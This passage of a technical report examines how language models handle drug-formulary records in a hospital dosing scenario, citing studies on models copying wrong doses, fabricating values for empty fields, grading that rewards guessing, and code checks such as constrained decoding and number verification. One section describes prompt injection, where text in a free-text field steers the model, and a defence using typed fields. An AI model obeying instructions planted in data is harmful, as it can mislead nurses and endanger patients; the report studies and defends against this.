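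### Wrong data that models accept

A model is more likely to accept a wrong value in the prompt when that value is close to the truth. Wu and colleagues give the example of olanzapine. The reference document listed a maximum daily dose of 30 mg for a certain use, while GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's reply |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
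| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model rejected the tenfold error but copied the one that was 50 percent too high. Rejecting wrong numbers didn't help much, since in three cases it gave another wrong number instead. Across the test, models copied a changed answer less often the further it was from the original. If a record listed 90 mg for Drug A instead of 60 mg, the error would therefore be more likely to reach the nurse than if it listed 600 mg.

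Models may accept even absurd data when they have not memorized a specific value that conflicts with them. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took clinical questions with abstracts or full texts of real trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an ordinary object or a toxic substance. In the resulting 809 questions, the evidence might support, for example, heroin or a bowling ball as a treatment. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as though the evidence were sound.

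Urging skepticism in the prompt did little, as replacing the real treatment still raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. The researchers also had another model flag implausible evidence and added its warnings to the prompt, but the two small models they tested this way still tended to follow the evidence.

Not all of these replies are clearly failures. The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, and a faithful answer can be absurd. Mo and colleagues accept that following the context is usually desirable. But a nurse would probably read such an answer as medical advice, so developers can't rely on the model to object to a dangerous record.

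### Outdated values, wrong units and the wrong patient

Whether the model's memory could reveal an error in the record depends on the kind of mistake.

A dose limit in the prompt may conflict with what the model learned in training because the limit is outdated or because the formulary has just corrected it. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer when a fact changes over time or is disputed. If this holds for doses, models would be least likely to follow the record when a limit has changed, which is when the record is most useful. Jeripity Venkata tested for this effect using the number of edits to Wikidata entries and found none, but the test mostly covered stable facts such as film directors.

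If the prompt contains both an old and a new limit, their format may influence which one the model uses. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two contradictory rules for the same mathematical problem, one in formal notation and one in plain language. Of the answers that matched one of the rules, 87 percent followed the formal one. By analogy, a model might follow an outdated JSON record over a newer safety notice in prose. The order of the rules had only a small effect in most comparisons, so placing the newer limit last may not help.

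Unit errors vary in size. If an import script treats micrograms as milligrams, the single-dose limit for Drug A becomes 20,000 mg, which a model may well reject. Confusing pounds with kilograms changes a patient's weight by a factor of only 2.2, so 70 kg becomes 154 kg. That weight is still plausible, but a dose based on it would be more than twice what it should be.

The model cannot detect that error from memory, because its training data contain nothing about this patient's weight. The same applies if the software fetches another patient's record. Suppose a nurse asks about a patient with kidney disease and the prompt contains the test results of someone with healthy kidneys. Every value is genuine and has the right unit. A reply could match the record exactly and still recommend a dangerous dose. The identifier check suggested earlier for drugs should therefore cover patients too.

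### Using disagreement as a warning

When a record disagrees with the model's memory, software can look for better evidence instead of letting the model choose between them. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system for medical questions that compares answers from the model's memory, local sources and newly retrieved evidence. If the new evidence contradicts the other two, it can replace their answer only if it is relevant, is of good quality and bears directly on the disagreement. But the system doesn't accept the other two as right just because they agree, since both may be out of date.

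The hospital software could ask the model for the dose of Drug A without showing it the record, compare the two values and alert a pharmacist if they differ. This only works if the model can usually give the correct dose from memory. GPT-4o got about 42 percent of the dose questions in *ClashEval* wrong from memory, so the software would have raised an alert for roughly that share of correct records. Staff would soon ignore the alerts. Even with a more accurate model, an alert should lead to a check of the source and should never change the dose automatically.

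### Instructions inside the data

A record can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, a risk known as *prompt injection*. Because the model reads instructions and data as one sequence, a free-text field, such as a supplier's comment or a note copied from a website, can influence the reply in ways the developer did not intend. Sun and colleagues warn that making models follow the supplied text more strictly could increase this risk. A model that uses the correct dose in a record instead of one learned in training may also be more likely to follow an unwanted instruction in that record.

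Typed fields reduce the exposure. If the software accepts only a number for `max_daily_dose_mg` and only listed values for the route of administration, neither field can hold a sentence. This works only if code enforces the types before the record reaches the prompt. Some fields, such as warnings, have to contain prose. The software can leave these out of the prompt when the question doesn't need them, or show their text to the nurse without passing it through the model.

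## Questions the data do not answer

A record can be correct, current and about the right drug but still lack the information the nurse needs. Suppose she asks whether a patient with poor kidney function should get a lower dose of Drug A, and the only relevant field, `renal_adjustment`, is null. Whether the data are sufficient to answer her depends on what the null means. If they are insufficient, the safe response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer for that reason.

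### What an empty field means

The null could mean that a pharmacist checked and found that no adjustment is needed, that nobody knows whether one is needed, or that an adjustment exists but nobody has entered it. The usual 60 mg a day would be safe in the first case, might be harmful in the second, and would probably be harmful in the third.

Database designers distinguish two ways to read missing information. Under the *closed-world* reading, anything missing from the data is false. This suits complete lists, such as a staff roster, where a nurse who is not listed for tonight is not on duty. Under the *open-world* reading, anything missing from the data is unknown. This suits data collected gradually, such as reports of drug interactions. For Drug A, the closed-world answer is "no adjustment is needed" and the open-world answer is "the record does not show whether an adjustment is needed".

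Applying the closed-world reading to incomplete data is the dangerous mistake. The prescription app described earlier risked this whenever it looked up an unmatched name and found no interactions. A single instruction in the prompt can't cover a whole record, because a missing value can mean different things in different fields. For example, a null in the field for the date a drug left the market probably means the drug is still on sale.

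A status field removes the ambiguity:

```
"renal_adjustment": {
  "status": "not_entered",
  "max_daily_dose_mg": null
}
```

| Status | Meaning | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| `none_needed` | A pharmacist checked, and the usual limits apply | The usual limits |
| `required` | The record gives a lower limit | The lower limit |
| `unknown` | A pharmacist checked and found too little evidence | No established dose; ask a pharmacist |
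| `not_entered` | Nobody has checked | The record is incomplete; consult the source |

When a hospital adds a status field to an old database, every existing null should become `not_entered`, because `none_needed` would present unfinished data entry as medical advice. The model can still change the meaning of a clear status by paraphrasing it, since "no adjustment is recorded" and "no adjustment is needed" differ by only one word.

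### Why models answer anyway

Models often fill a gap with a plausible value even when the prompt tells them not to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They attribute this behavior partly to the way developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected scores are:

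```
answer:   p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
abstain:  0
```

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who optimize models for these tests may be teaching them to guess.

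A penalty of *k* points for each wrong answer changes the calculation. Answering now pays only if:

```
p − k × (1 − p) > 0,   which means   p > k / (1 + k)
```

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then raises the expected score exactly when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) If a model has a 30 percent chance of guessing the right renal dose for Drug A, its expected score for guessing is 0.3 points without a penalty, −0.4 with a penalty of 1 and −6 with a penalty of 9.

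Human preferences may add to the pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models used to train language models inherit this preference. The problem is probably worse for uncommon drugs, since *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rare in their training data.

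The argument about grading appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The 2025 version proves that guessing maximizes the score on right-or-wrong tests. It is reasonable to infer that such tests cause models to guess, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### What the argument implies for supplied data

Kalai and colleagues note that their argument also covers models with retrieval, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no confident answer. A null in the record leaves the model in the same position. The argument does little to explain errors made when the record does contain the answer. A model that has read "20" in the right field should give that value a very high probability, so answering is the best choice under any reasonable penalty for errors.

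The argument does not show that fabrication is inevitable either. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects that conclusion because models can abstain when uncertain.

A confidence threshold is also the wrong test for dosing software, because it depends only on how likely an answer is to be true, whatever its source. A model might be 95 percent sure from its training that drugs like Drug A need half the usual dose in kidney disease. With a threshold of 0.9, it should answer, even though the answer would not come from the formulary. A hospital that wants answers only from its own data has to ask whether the record contains the answer.

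### Tests of abstention

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions in almost this way. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a false one, so a context with an outdated dose limit would still count as sufficient. Human annotators labeled 115 pairs of question and context, 63 as sufficient and 52 as insufficient. The table gives the percentage of each kind of reply from five models, all released in 2024.

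| Model | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 3.2 | 25.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |

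Every model abstained on at least half of the questions that the context could not answer, but gave wrong answers to 15 to 40 percent of them. With only 52 questions, each reply counts for almost two percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. According to the paper's introduction, models tend to hallucinate more than they abstain in this situation, but that fits the paper's larger benchmarks better than this hand-labeled set.

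Models abstained less when given context. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, Claude's from 84.1 to 52 percent, and GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence. But a developer would want some of this drop. Gemini's 100 percent rate comes from a benchmark where 77.4 percent of questions had sufficient context, so a model that relied perfectly on the context would have abstained on about 23 percent.

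*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the same researchers, gives a more worrying figure. Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions incorrectly without any context and 66.1 percent incorrectly with insufficient context. The second figure seems to cover only the questions with insufficient context, which may have been harder, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Still, Drug A's record is this kind of context. It is clearly relevant but lacks the renal dose, and it contains the numbers 20 and 60, either of which could be mistaken for that dose.

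On the larger benchmarks, the three strongest models answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly despite insufficient context. They knew some answers from training and guessed others, and a guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50 percent chance of being right. "Does Drug A need a lower dose in kidney disease?" is a yes-or-no question, so a few correct replies in a test would be weak evidence of where the model got them.

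Training a model to abstain proved difficult. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to 400 that lacked sufficient context. On one benchmark, its abstention rate fell from 11.8 to 2.2 percent, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 percent. The same training without any "I don't know" answers cut abstention to zero, so the examples with ordinary answers apparently increased the model's tendency to answer by more than the "I don't know" examples reduced it.

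Models also answer some questions when the structured data they are given lack the necessary information. In *SKA-Bench*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models questions about knowledge graphs, tables, and each combined with text, after removing every triple, row or passage needed for the answer. Averaged over the four kinds of data, refusal rates ranged from 50.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 83.4 percent for TableGPT-2, a model specialized in tables. GPT-4o refused 79.8 percent of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 78.7 percent. On tables alone, the highest refusal rate was 73.6 percent.

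The lower rate for tables may partly reflect the closed-world reading, which takes a table as complete. One question asks on which date a football team scored no points. With the row for that date removed, a reader who takes the table as complete would answer "on none", but the benchmark expects "I don't know" or another refusal. A formulary with a missing row creates the same ambiguity.

A high refusal rate isn't enough to recommend a model, because this test contains only unanswerable questions and a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. TableGPT-2 refused most often, but on answerable questions about tables of about 4,000 tokens it scored 24 out of 100, compared with 62 for DeepSeek-R1.

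### A study of 35 models

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured fabrication on a much larger scale, with 35 open-weight models and more than 4,000 test runs. Roig first filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. This gave a complete record of what the documents did and did not contain, so a program could score every answer.

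Two kinds of question had no answer in the data. Some were about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, such as a nurse's question about a drug that is not in the formulary. Others were about optional fields missing from a particular document, such as Drug A's renal adjustment. Roig reports one fabrication rate for both kinds, so the results don't show how often models fabricated answers about missing fields alone.

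Each model answered at four temperature settings, which control how much randomness the software uses when it picks tokens. Roig reports each model's lowest fabrication rate. With 32,000 tokens of documents, that rate ranged from 1.19 percent for GLM 4.5 to 78.27 percent for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, with a median of about 25 percent. Seven models stayed below 10 percent. (The text gives 17 as the number of models above 25 percent, but the paper's table lists 20.) These are best cases, since a developer would have to test a model to find the temperature that suits it. In 53 percent of the combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature produced less fabrication than a temperature of zero, which is equivalent to greedy decoding.

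How well a model found facts did not predict how well it recognized that facts were missing. The table gives percentages for five of the models, with each figure taken at the best temperature for that measure.

| Model | Facts found, 32K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5 | 3.4 | 12.4 | Not tested |
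| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 49.5 | 56.7 | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts about equally well, but Llama 3.1 70B fabricated answers almost 15 times as often. A developer who tests only whether a model can report Drug A's dose limits will not learn how it answers the renal question. Model size was also a poor predictor of fabrication. Llama 3.1 405B fabricated answers 26.5 percent of the time, and several much smaller models did so less often.

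Roig tested 26 models on documents of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and overall accuracy, across all types of question, fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points and GLM 4.7 only 3.2, while one very small model gained 3.8. Fabrication contributed less to this fall than the paper suggests. Its table of best-case rates implies that fabrication rose by a median of about 4 points, and in seven of the 26 models it fell.

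Roig tested only 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and all had fabrication rates of at least 10 percent. The five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not among them, so the result doesn't show that low rates are impossible with such long inputs.

Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, developed the test method, and nobody has yet replicated the results independently. The study includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Its shortest input is several hundred times as long as Drug A's record. Noticing an explicit null in a short record is probably easier than establishing that a fact appears nowhere in a long set of documents, so the study may overstate the error rate for software that fetches a single record.

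### The cost of too much abstention

Software that never answers avoids fabrication, but it also fails a nurse who needs a dose. In the hand-labeled test by Joren and colleagues, which model looks best depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for all 115 questions, and the last three columns apply the penalties that correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

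| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 16 | 35 | 48 | 16 | −80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 21 | 35 | 38 | −4 | −130 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 30 | 27 | 28 | −32 | −212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53 | 21 | 41 | 32 | −10 | −136 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50 | 34 | 31 | 16 | −52 | −256 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro beats Gemini 1.5 Flash by 58 to 53. A penalty of 1 reverses the order. With a penalty of 9, a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0 and beat all five models. However, the prompts did not mention a penalty, and mentioning one might have made the models' answers more cautious.

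That last result depends on treating abstention as free. In a hospital, the nurse has to look elsewhere or wait for a pharmacist, and a delayed dose can also do harm. If each abstention costs *c* points, answering is better when:

```
p − k × (1 − p) > −c,   which means   p > (k − c) / (1 + k)
```

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 9, adding a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 0.9 to 0.8. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties in general benchmarks on real harm, because the harm differs between applications and users. A hospital has a single application and can at least estimate the harm from wrong answers and from abstentions, perhaps setting a higher penalty for a wrong dose than for a wrong storage temperature.

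Staff who often get no answer may also go back to a general chatbot that has no access to the formulary. A model that abstains too often can score well on precision, as in the Formula 1 test, while leaving out facts that the nurse needs.

A model can fabricate little without missing many of the facts that are present. In Roig's study, GLM 4.5 fabricated least and still found 97.7 percent of those facts. Among the models Joren and colleagues tested, Claude made the fewest errors with sufficient context (2 of 63) but declined to answer 7 questions it could have answered from the context.

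Software can avoid most needless refusals by deciding for each question whether to block an answer. When the question concerns one named field, code can read the status and block an answer only if the value is missing. When no single field settles the question, the software needs a judgment of whether the data are sufficient. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro make this judgment, and it agreed with the human labels in 93 percent of 115 cases. It would have blocked about four answerable questions and let through about four unanswerable ones. They got better results by combining such a judgment from a smaller model with the answering model's own confidence. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percent on the questions the system answered, and it let the developer choose how often the system abstains.

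The software can also answer part of a question and abstain on the rest. For the patient with kidney disease, a useful reply would give the usual limits of 20 mg per dose and 60 mg per day, warn that the formulary has no entry for reduced kidney function, and refer the nurse to a pharmacist before she gives the drug.

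## Checks in code around the model

Data in the prompt can make a wrong dose unlikely, but only code can rule it out. Code can block tokens, check finished replies, and fill in some values itself.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding starts from a schema for the reply. Suppose the hospital wants a dosing schedule for Drug A and gives the drug only in full doses. After fetching the record, the software builds a schema for this one request and enters the record's maximum single dose as the only permitted dose:

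```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "dose_mg":    {"enum": [20]},
    "interval_h": {"enum": [6, 8, 12, 24]}
  },
  "required": ["dose_mg", "interval_h"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `enum` introduces a list of permitted values. A program turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define every valid reply:

```
reply    → { "dose_mg": dose, "interval_h": interval }
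dose     → 20
interval → 6 | 8 | 12 | 24
```

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The software compiles the rules into a state machine, which tracks how far the reply has got and which tokens can come next. At each step, the software masks the tokens that the rules don't allow by setting their scores to minus infinity. It then picks a token, updates the state and repeats until the object is complete.

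After `"dose_mg":`, the grammar allows only the value 20. The table reuses the invented scores from the earlier example without the record, where the model scored 40 mg highest.

| Next token | Score | Probability | Score after masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | 2 | 0.665 | −∞ | 0 |
| "20" | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 1 |
| "10" | 0 | 0.090 | −∞ | 0 |

The model now writes 20 whatever it learned in training. In general, masking divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens:

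```
p_masked(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over allowed tokens)
```

This formula also shows that masking can make a dangerous reply more likely. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.60 at the interval field, "8" a probability of 0.30, and tokens outside the list the remaining 0.10. Masking raises "6" to 0.67 and "8" to 0.33, but 20 mg every six hours is the schedule that exceeds the daily limit. Masking guarantees the form of the reply and the set of possible values, but not the right choice among them. The developer could have code remove 6 from the list, but then the code would be solving the dosing problem before the model started.

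A mask can also force the model to invent a value. If the schema requires a number for the renal dose, the model must write one even when the record contains none. The schema should therefore allow a value such as `not_entered`. If the software fetches the record of Drug A XR by mistake, the same code will force the model to write 60.

### Effects on the content

Constrained decoding is very effective at fixing format errors. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constraints raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 78.6 and 92.9 percent, depending on the model, to 100 percent. The starting percentages match 11 and 13 tasks out of 14, so the gain may be only one to three tasks per model. Constraints fixed values of the wrong type, but not failures to follow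 instructions, such as errors in tasks that needed several function calls.

Some developers worry that masking makes the content worse. *OMNISTRUCT* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with and without OpenAI's constrained mode on 15 datasets. Ten scores were lower with constraints and five were higher, but none changed by more than 3.3 points.

Matveev found much larger changes in individual models. In the test, 21 models wrote four kinds of business record as JSON. With constraints, the share of correct first attempts fell from 92.5 to 35 percent for Hermes 4 405B and rose from 0 to 75 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The average over all models and cases barely changed, from 71.3 to 70.3 percent. According to the paper's summary, plain JSON also had the best accuracy after repair attempts, but the paper's table shows higher accuracy for constrained JSON in all four cases.

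*Constrained Decoding* (2026) attributes most of the reported losses to changes in the prompt. A developer who switches from free text to constrained JSON usually changes the instructions too, and these changes accounted for most of the gap in tests of eleven open models. The paper also argues mathematically that masking does no harm if the prompt and expected format stay the same. Prompt changes do not explain the fall in Hermes 4, because Matveev used the same prompt with and without constraints. It would be sensible for a hospital to test the exact model and provider it plans to use.

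### Correct values in the wrong place

A reply can fit its schema and contain every correct value but attach some of them to the wrong patient. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, gave six open-weight models flat lists of records and asked them to regroup them as nested JSON. The prompt supplied every value and grouping rule, so the models had nothing to look up or infer. Regrouping a hospital's list of prescriptions by ward and patient would be a similar task.

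With 48 records, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2 percent of the values but put only 53.4 percent of them in the right place. Of the misplaced values that the researchers could trace, 98.6 percent had moved with the rest of their record. A prescription could therefore appear complete and plausible under the wrong patient. Larger models did better on the same task. Gemma 4 31B got 23 of 24 outputs entirely right.

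The models made two kinds of mistake. They sometimes put a record in a valid but wrong group, such as a student from Class 1 in Class 2, and sometimes broke the nesting, for example by closing a group too early. Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy for each. They sorted the input into the order of the desired output to prevent wrong grouping, since the model then did not have to gather scattered records. They also had the model write each record as a separate entry labeled with its full path, such as school, class and student, to prevent broken nesting.

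The researchers fixed their predictions before generating new test data. The table gives the number of entirely correct outputs out of 48.

| Model | Neither remedy | Sorted input | Full paths | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 | 47 | 0 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 | 10 | 13 | 48 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0 | 19 | 0 | 48 |

Both remedies together also produced 48 correct outputs out of 48 for each model on real data about protein structures.

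Constrained decoding helped only with nesting. With sorted input and a grammar that enforced the nesting, Ministral got every output right. Gemma no longer closed groups too early, but most of the affected outputs then lacked an entire top-level group. This stopped when the grammar also enforced the number of groups. Such a grammar doesn't specify which record belongs where, so it would accept a prescription under the wrong patient.

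The researchers used a simple program to produce the correct answers, and a hospital could group its prescriptions with a similar one. If a model has to write nested output, the checking code should compare each value together with its position. Code that only checks whether the values are present would accept nearly all of Gemma's output.

### Values written by code

The schema for Drug A allowed only one dose, so the model added nothing by writing it. Code can insert such values instead. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had models write the names of fields as placeholders, which a parser then replaced with values from the data:

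```
Template:  Give at most {{max_single_dose_mg}} mg per dose.
Result:    Give at most 20 mg per dose.
```

A model that writes placeholders instead of digits can't turn 20 into 2, but it can still choose the wrong field. In summaries of 20 basketball games, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right field for more than 99 percent of placeholders. Searching ordinary text for values and linking each one to a field with the same value found the right field only 35 to 46 percent of the time. A matching number in the data is therefore weak evidence that the model used the right field.

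Placeholders also let readers see where a number came from. In a study, 60 participants checked summaries 20 percent faster and felt slightly more confident when they could see the source of each value. However, they were no better at finding errors, so it is doubtful that the added confidence would be a benefit in a hospital.

The model still writes the words around the placeholder. For example, "Give at least {{max_single_dose_mg}} mg per dose" would display the correct number but dangerously present the maximum dose as a minimum.

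Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that divides the work field by field. The prototype used a single prompt to turn shift logs from an industrial site into JSON summaries. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections.

The developers then checked whether the input already contained the value of each output field. It did for more than half of the fields, including timestamps, identifiers and severity levels. Code now copies these values, and the model supplies only those that need interpretation, such as the event type. Code then combines the two sets of values using the identifier of each log entry. If the model returns its own value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

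This raised the share of complete summaries from 0 to 47 percent. The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, which left some sections empty. The developers then used code to add an entry stating what the code had checked and that it had found nothing, much like the status field suggested for Drug A's renal adjustment. The share rose to 73 percent and then to 100 percent.

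That figure measures only whether the required content was present, not whether the model's interpretations were right. The test used 15 synthetic logs, and the developers seem to have made their corrections on the same logs. But the copied fields matched the source in every test, as expected when no model writes them. For Drug A, code can copy the whole record to the screen, and the model only has to interpret the nurse's question and explain the limits.

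### Queries built by code

Code can also build a database query from a few choices made by the model. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) tested this with Joern, a program analysis tool with its own query language. Models received 20 requests, such as one to trace how user input reaches a database call. In one setup, the model wrote the query itself. In another, it filled in a small JSON object with the type of query and the relevant names, and code built the query from that. In a third, the model worked as an agent that called analysis tools step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

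| Model | Model writes query | Code builds query | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | Excluded |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |

The agent did worst, even though with Qwen 2.5 72B it used about eight times as many tokens as the JSON method. Narasimhan excluded the agent results for Llama 3.3 70B because of technical failures. The small models gained little from the JSON method because 35 to 47 percent of their attempts did not run, mostly due to invalid JSON. Constrained decoding could probably fix this, but Narasimhan did not test it.

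The two large models always produced valid JSON, but more than 40 percent of their results were still wrong, because the model had chosen the wrong values or the schema could not express the request. Narasimhan wrote both the tasks and the code that built the queries, and that code covered every task, so the comparison may favor the JSON method. A nurse's request would often be simpler. The model might only have to choose among "maximum dose", "schedule" and "interactions", while the software takes the drug's identifier from the open page.

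### Verifying numbers

When the model does write numbers, code can check each one before the nurse sees it. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes giving every value in the supplied data an identifier. The model must put each number in a tag with the identifier of its source. The program that displays the reply looks up the value and marks the number as verified only if the two match. A number without a tag, or with an unknown identifier, stays unverified. The model can't fake the mark by writing a check mark in its reply, because the display program adds the mark itself.

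The developer decides what counts as a match. Options include exact equality, rounding, and a tolerance for words such as "about". Solatorio suggests exact equality for clinical doses, and the rule for rounding shows why:

```
match if round(number in reply) = round(number in record)
```

Suppose a record gives a limit of 1.6 mg and the rule rounds to whole milligrams. Both 1.6 and 2.4 round to 2, so the program would verify a reply of 2.4 mg, which is 50 percent too high.

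A check that requires an exact match can reject a number because of harmless rounding. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave economic growth in the Philippines as 5.69201612823412 percent, and the program flagged the model's 5.69. Dose limits have few digits, so this should rarely be a problem in a formulary.

A verified number can still have the wrong meaning. If the model writes "the maximum single dose is 60 mg" and tags 60 with the identifier of the daily maximum, the number passes. The protocol also can't yet verify calculated values, such as the 80 mg total for a schedule, because no record contains them. Solatorio reports no figures on how reliably models add the tags. The proposed design still shows untagged numbers, but without a mark. A busy nurse may not notice that the mark is missing, so dosing software should withhold any reply that contains an untagged number.

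### Verifier loops

A verifier is a program that compares the claims in a reply with the source data. When it finds an error, the software can prompt the model to revise the reply. Santillana used this method for the explanations of Formula 1 strategy described earlier. The verifier lists contradicted claims for the model to correct and relevant facts for it to add, and the check and revision repeat for a few rounds.

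In English, the loop raised the precision of GPT-5.4 mini from 0.640 to 0.881, but about one claim in eight still lacked support. The same type of program apparently guided the revisions and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from wording that suits the program. The starting point is also unclear, because the paper elsewhere gives this model a precision of 0.742 with the same type of scoring and no loop. Santillana says that recall improved too, but gives no figures.

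Each retry is also another chance for an error to go undetected. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the verifier catches 90 percent of wrong replies and never rejects a correct one. The table shows the outcomes.

| Attempts allowed | Wrong replies shown | Questions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.07% |

Retries almost eliminate the work for the pharmacist but slightly increase the number of wrong replies that reach the nurse. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a model that misreads a field once may misread it again, and under greedy decoding an unchanged prompt should produce the same reply. The software therefore has to specify in the retry prompt which check failed.

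### A checking procedure for Drug A

Suppose the model proposes 20 mg of Drug A every six hours. The software can check the proposal as follows:

1. Fetch the record by the identifier of the drug on the nurse's screen. Stop if the record is for another drug or lacks a limit.
2. Check that the reply contains a dose in milligrams and an interval in hours, both of them numbers above zero.
3. Compare the dose with the maximum single dose. It passes, because 20 does not exceed 20.
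4. Compare the interval with the minimum interval. It passes, because 6 is not less than 6.
5. Calculate the daily total: 20 × 24/6 = 80 mg.
6. Reject the schedule, because 80 mg exceeds the daily maximum of 60 mg.
7. Tell the model which check failed and allow two more attempts. If neither passes, send the question to a pharmacist.

On the second attempt, the model might propose 20 mg every eight hours, which passes.

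The formula in step 5 works only for intervals that divide evenly into 24. For 17 mg every seven hours it gives 58.3 mg, which is under the limit. But a patient who takes doses at hours 0, 7, 14 and 21 gets 68 mg within 24 hours. The code should either round 24/*h* up to a whole number of doses or accept only intervals such as 6, 8 and 12 hours.

Because the record contains only limits, the procedure can't detect a dose that is too low. A schedule of 1 mg once a day would pass every step. The code also doesn't account for what the patient has already taken today. If the patient has kidney disease, the software should stop before step 2, because the renal field is empty.

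### What each check misses

| Check | What it prevents or catches | Wrong record | Misleading prose | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Invalid format and values outside the schema | Misses | Misses | Prevents missing required fields |
| Placeholders | Miscopied values | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Copying by code | Errors in copied fields | Misses | Misses in text the model writes | Prevents in copied fields |
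| Queries built by code | Invalid queries | Misses if the request names the wrong drug | Does not apply | Misses if the request leaves out a condition |
| Number verification | Tagged numbers that differ from their source | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Verifier loop | Contradictions of the kinds it recognizes | Misses if it uses the same record | Mostly misses | Catches listed facts |
| Dose calculation | Schedules above the limits | Misses without step 1 | Misses | Misses |

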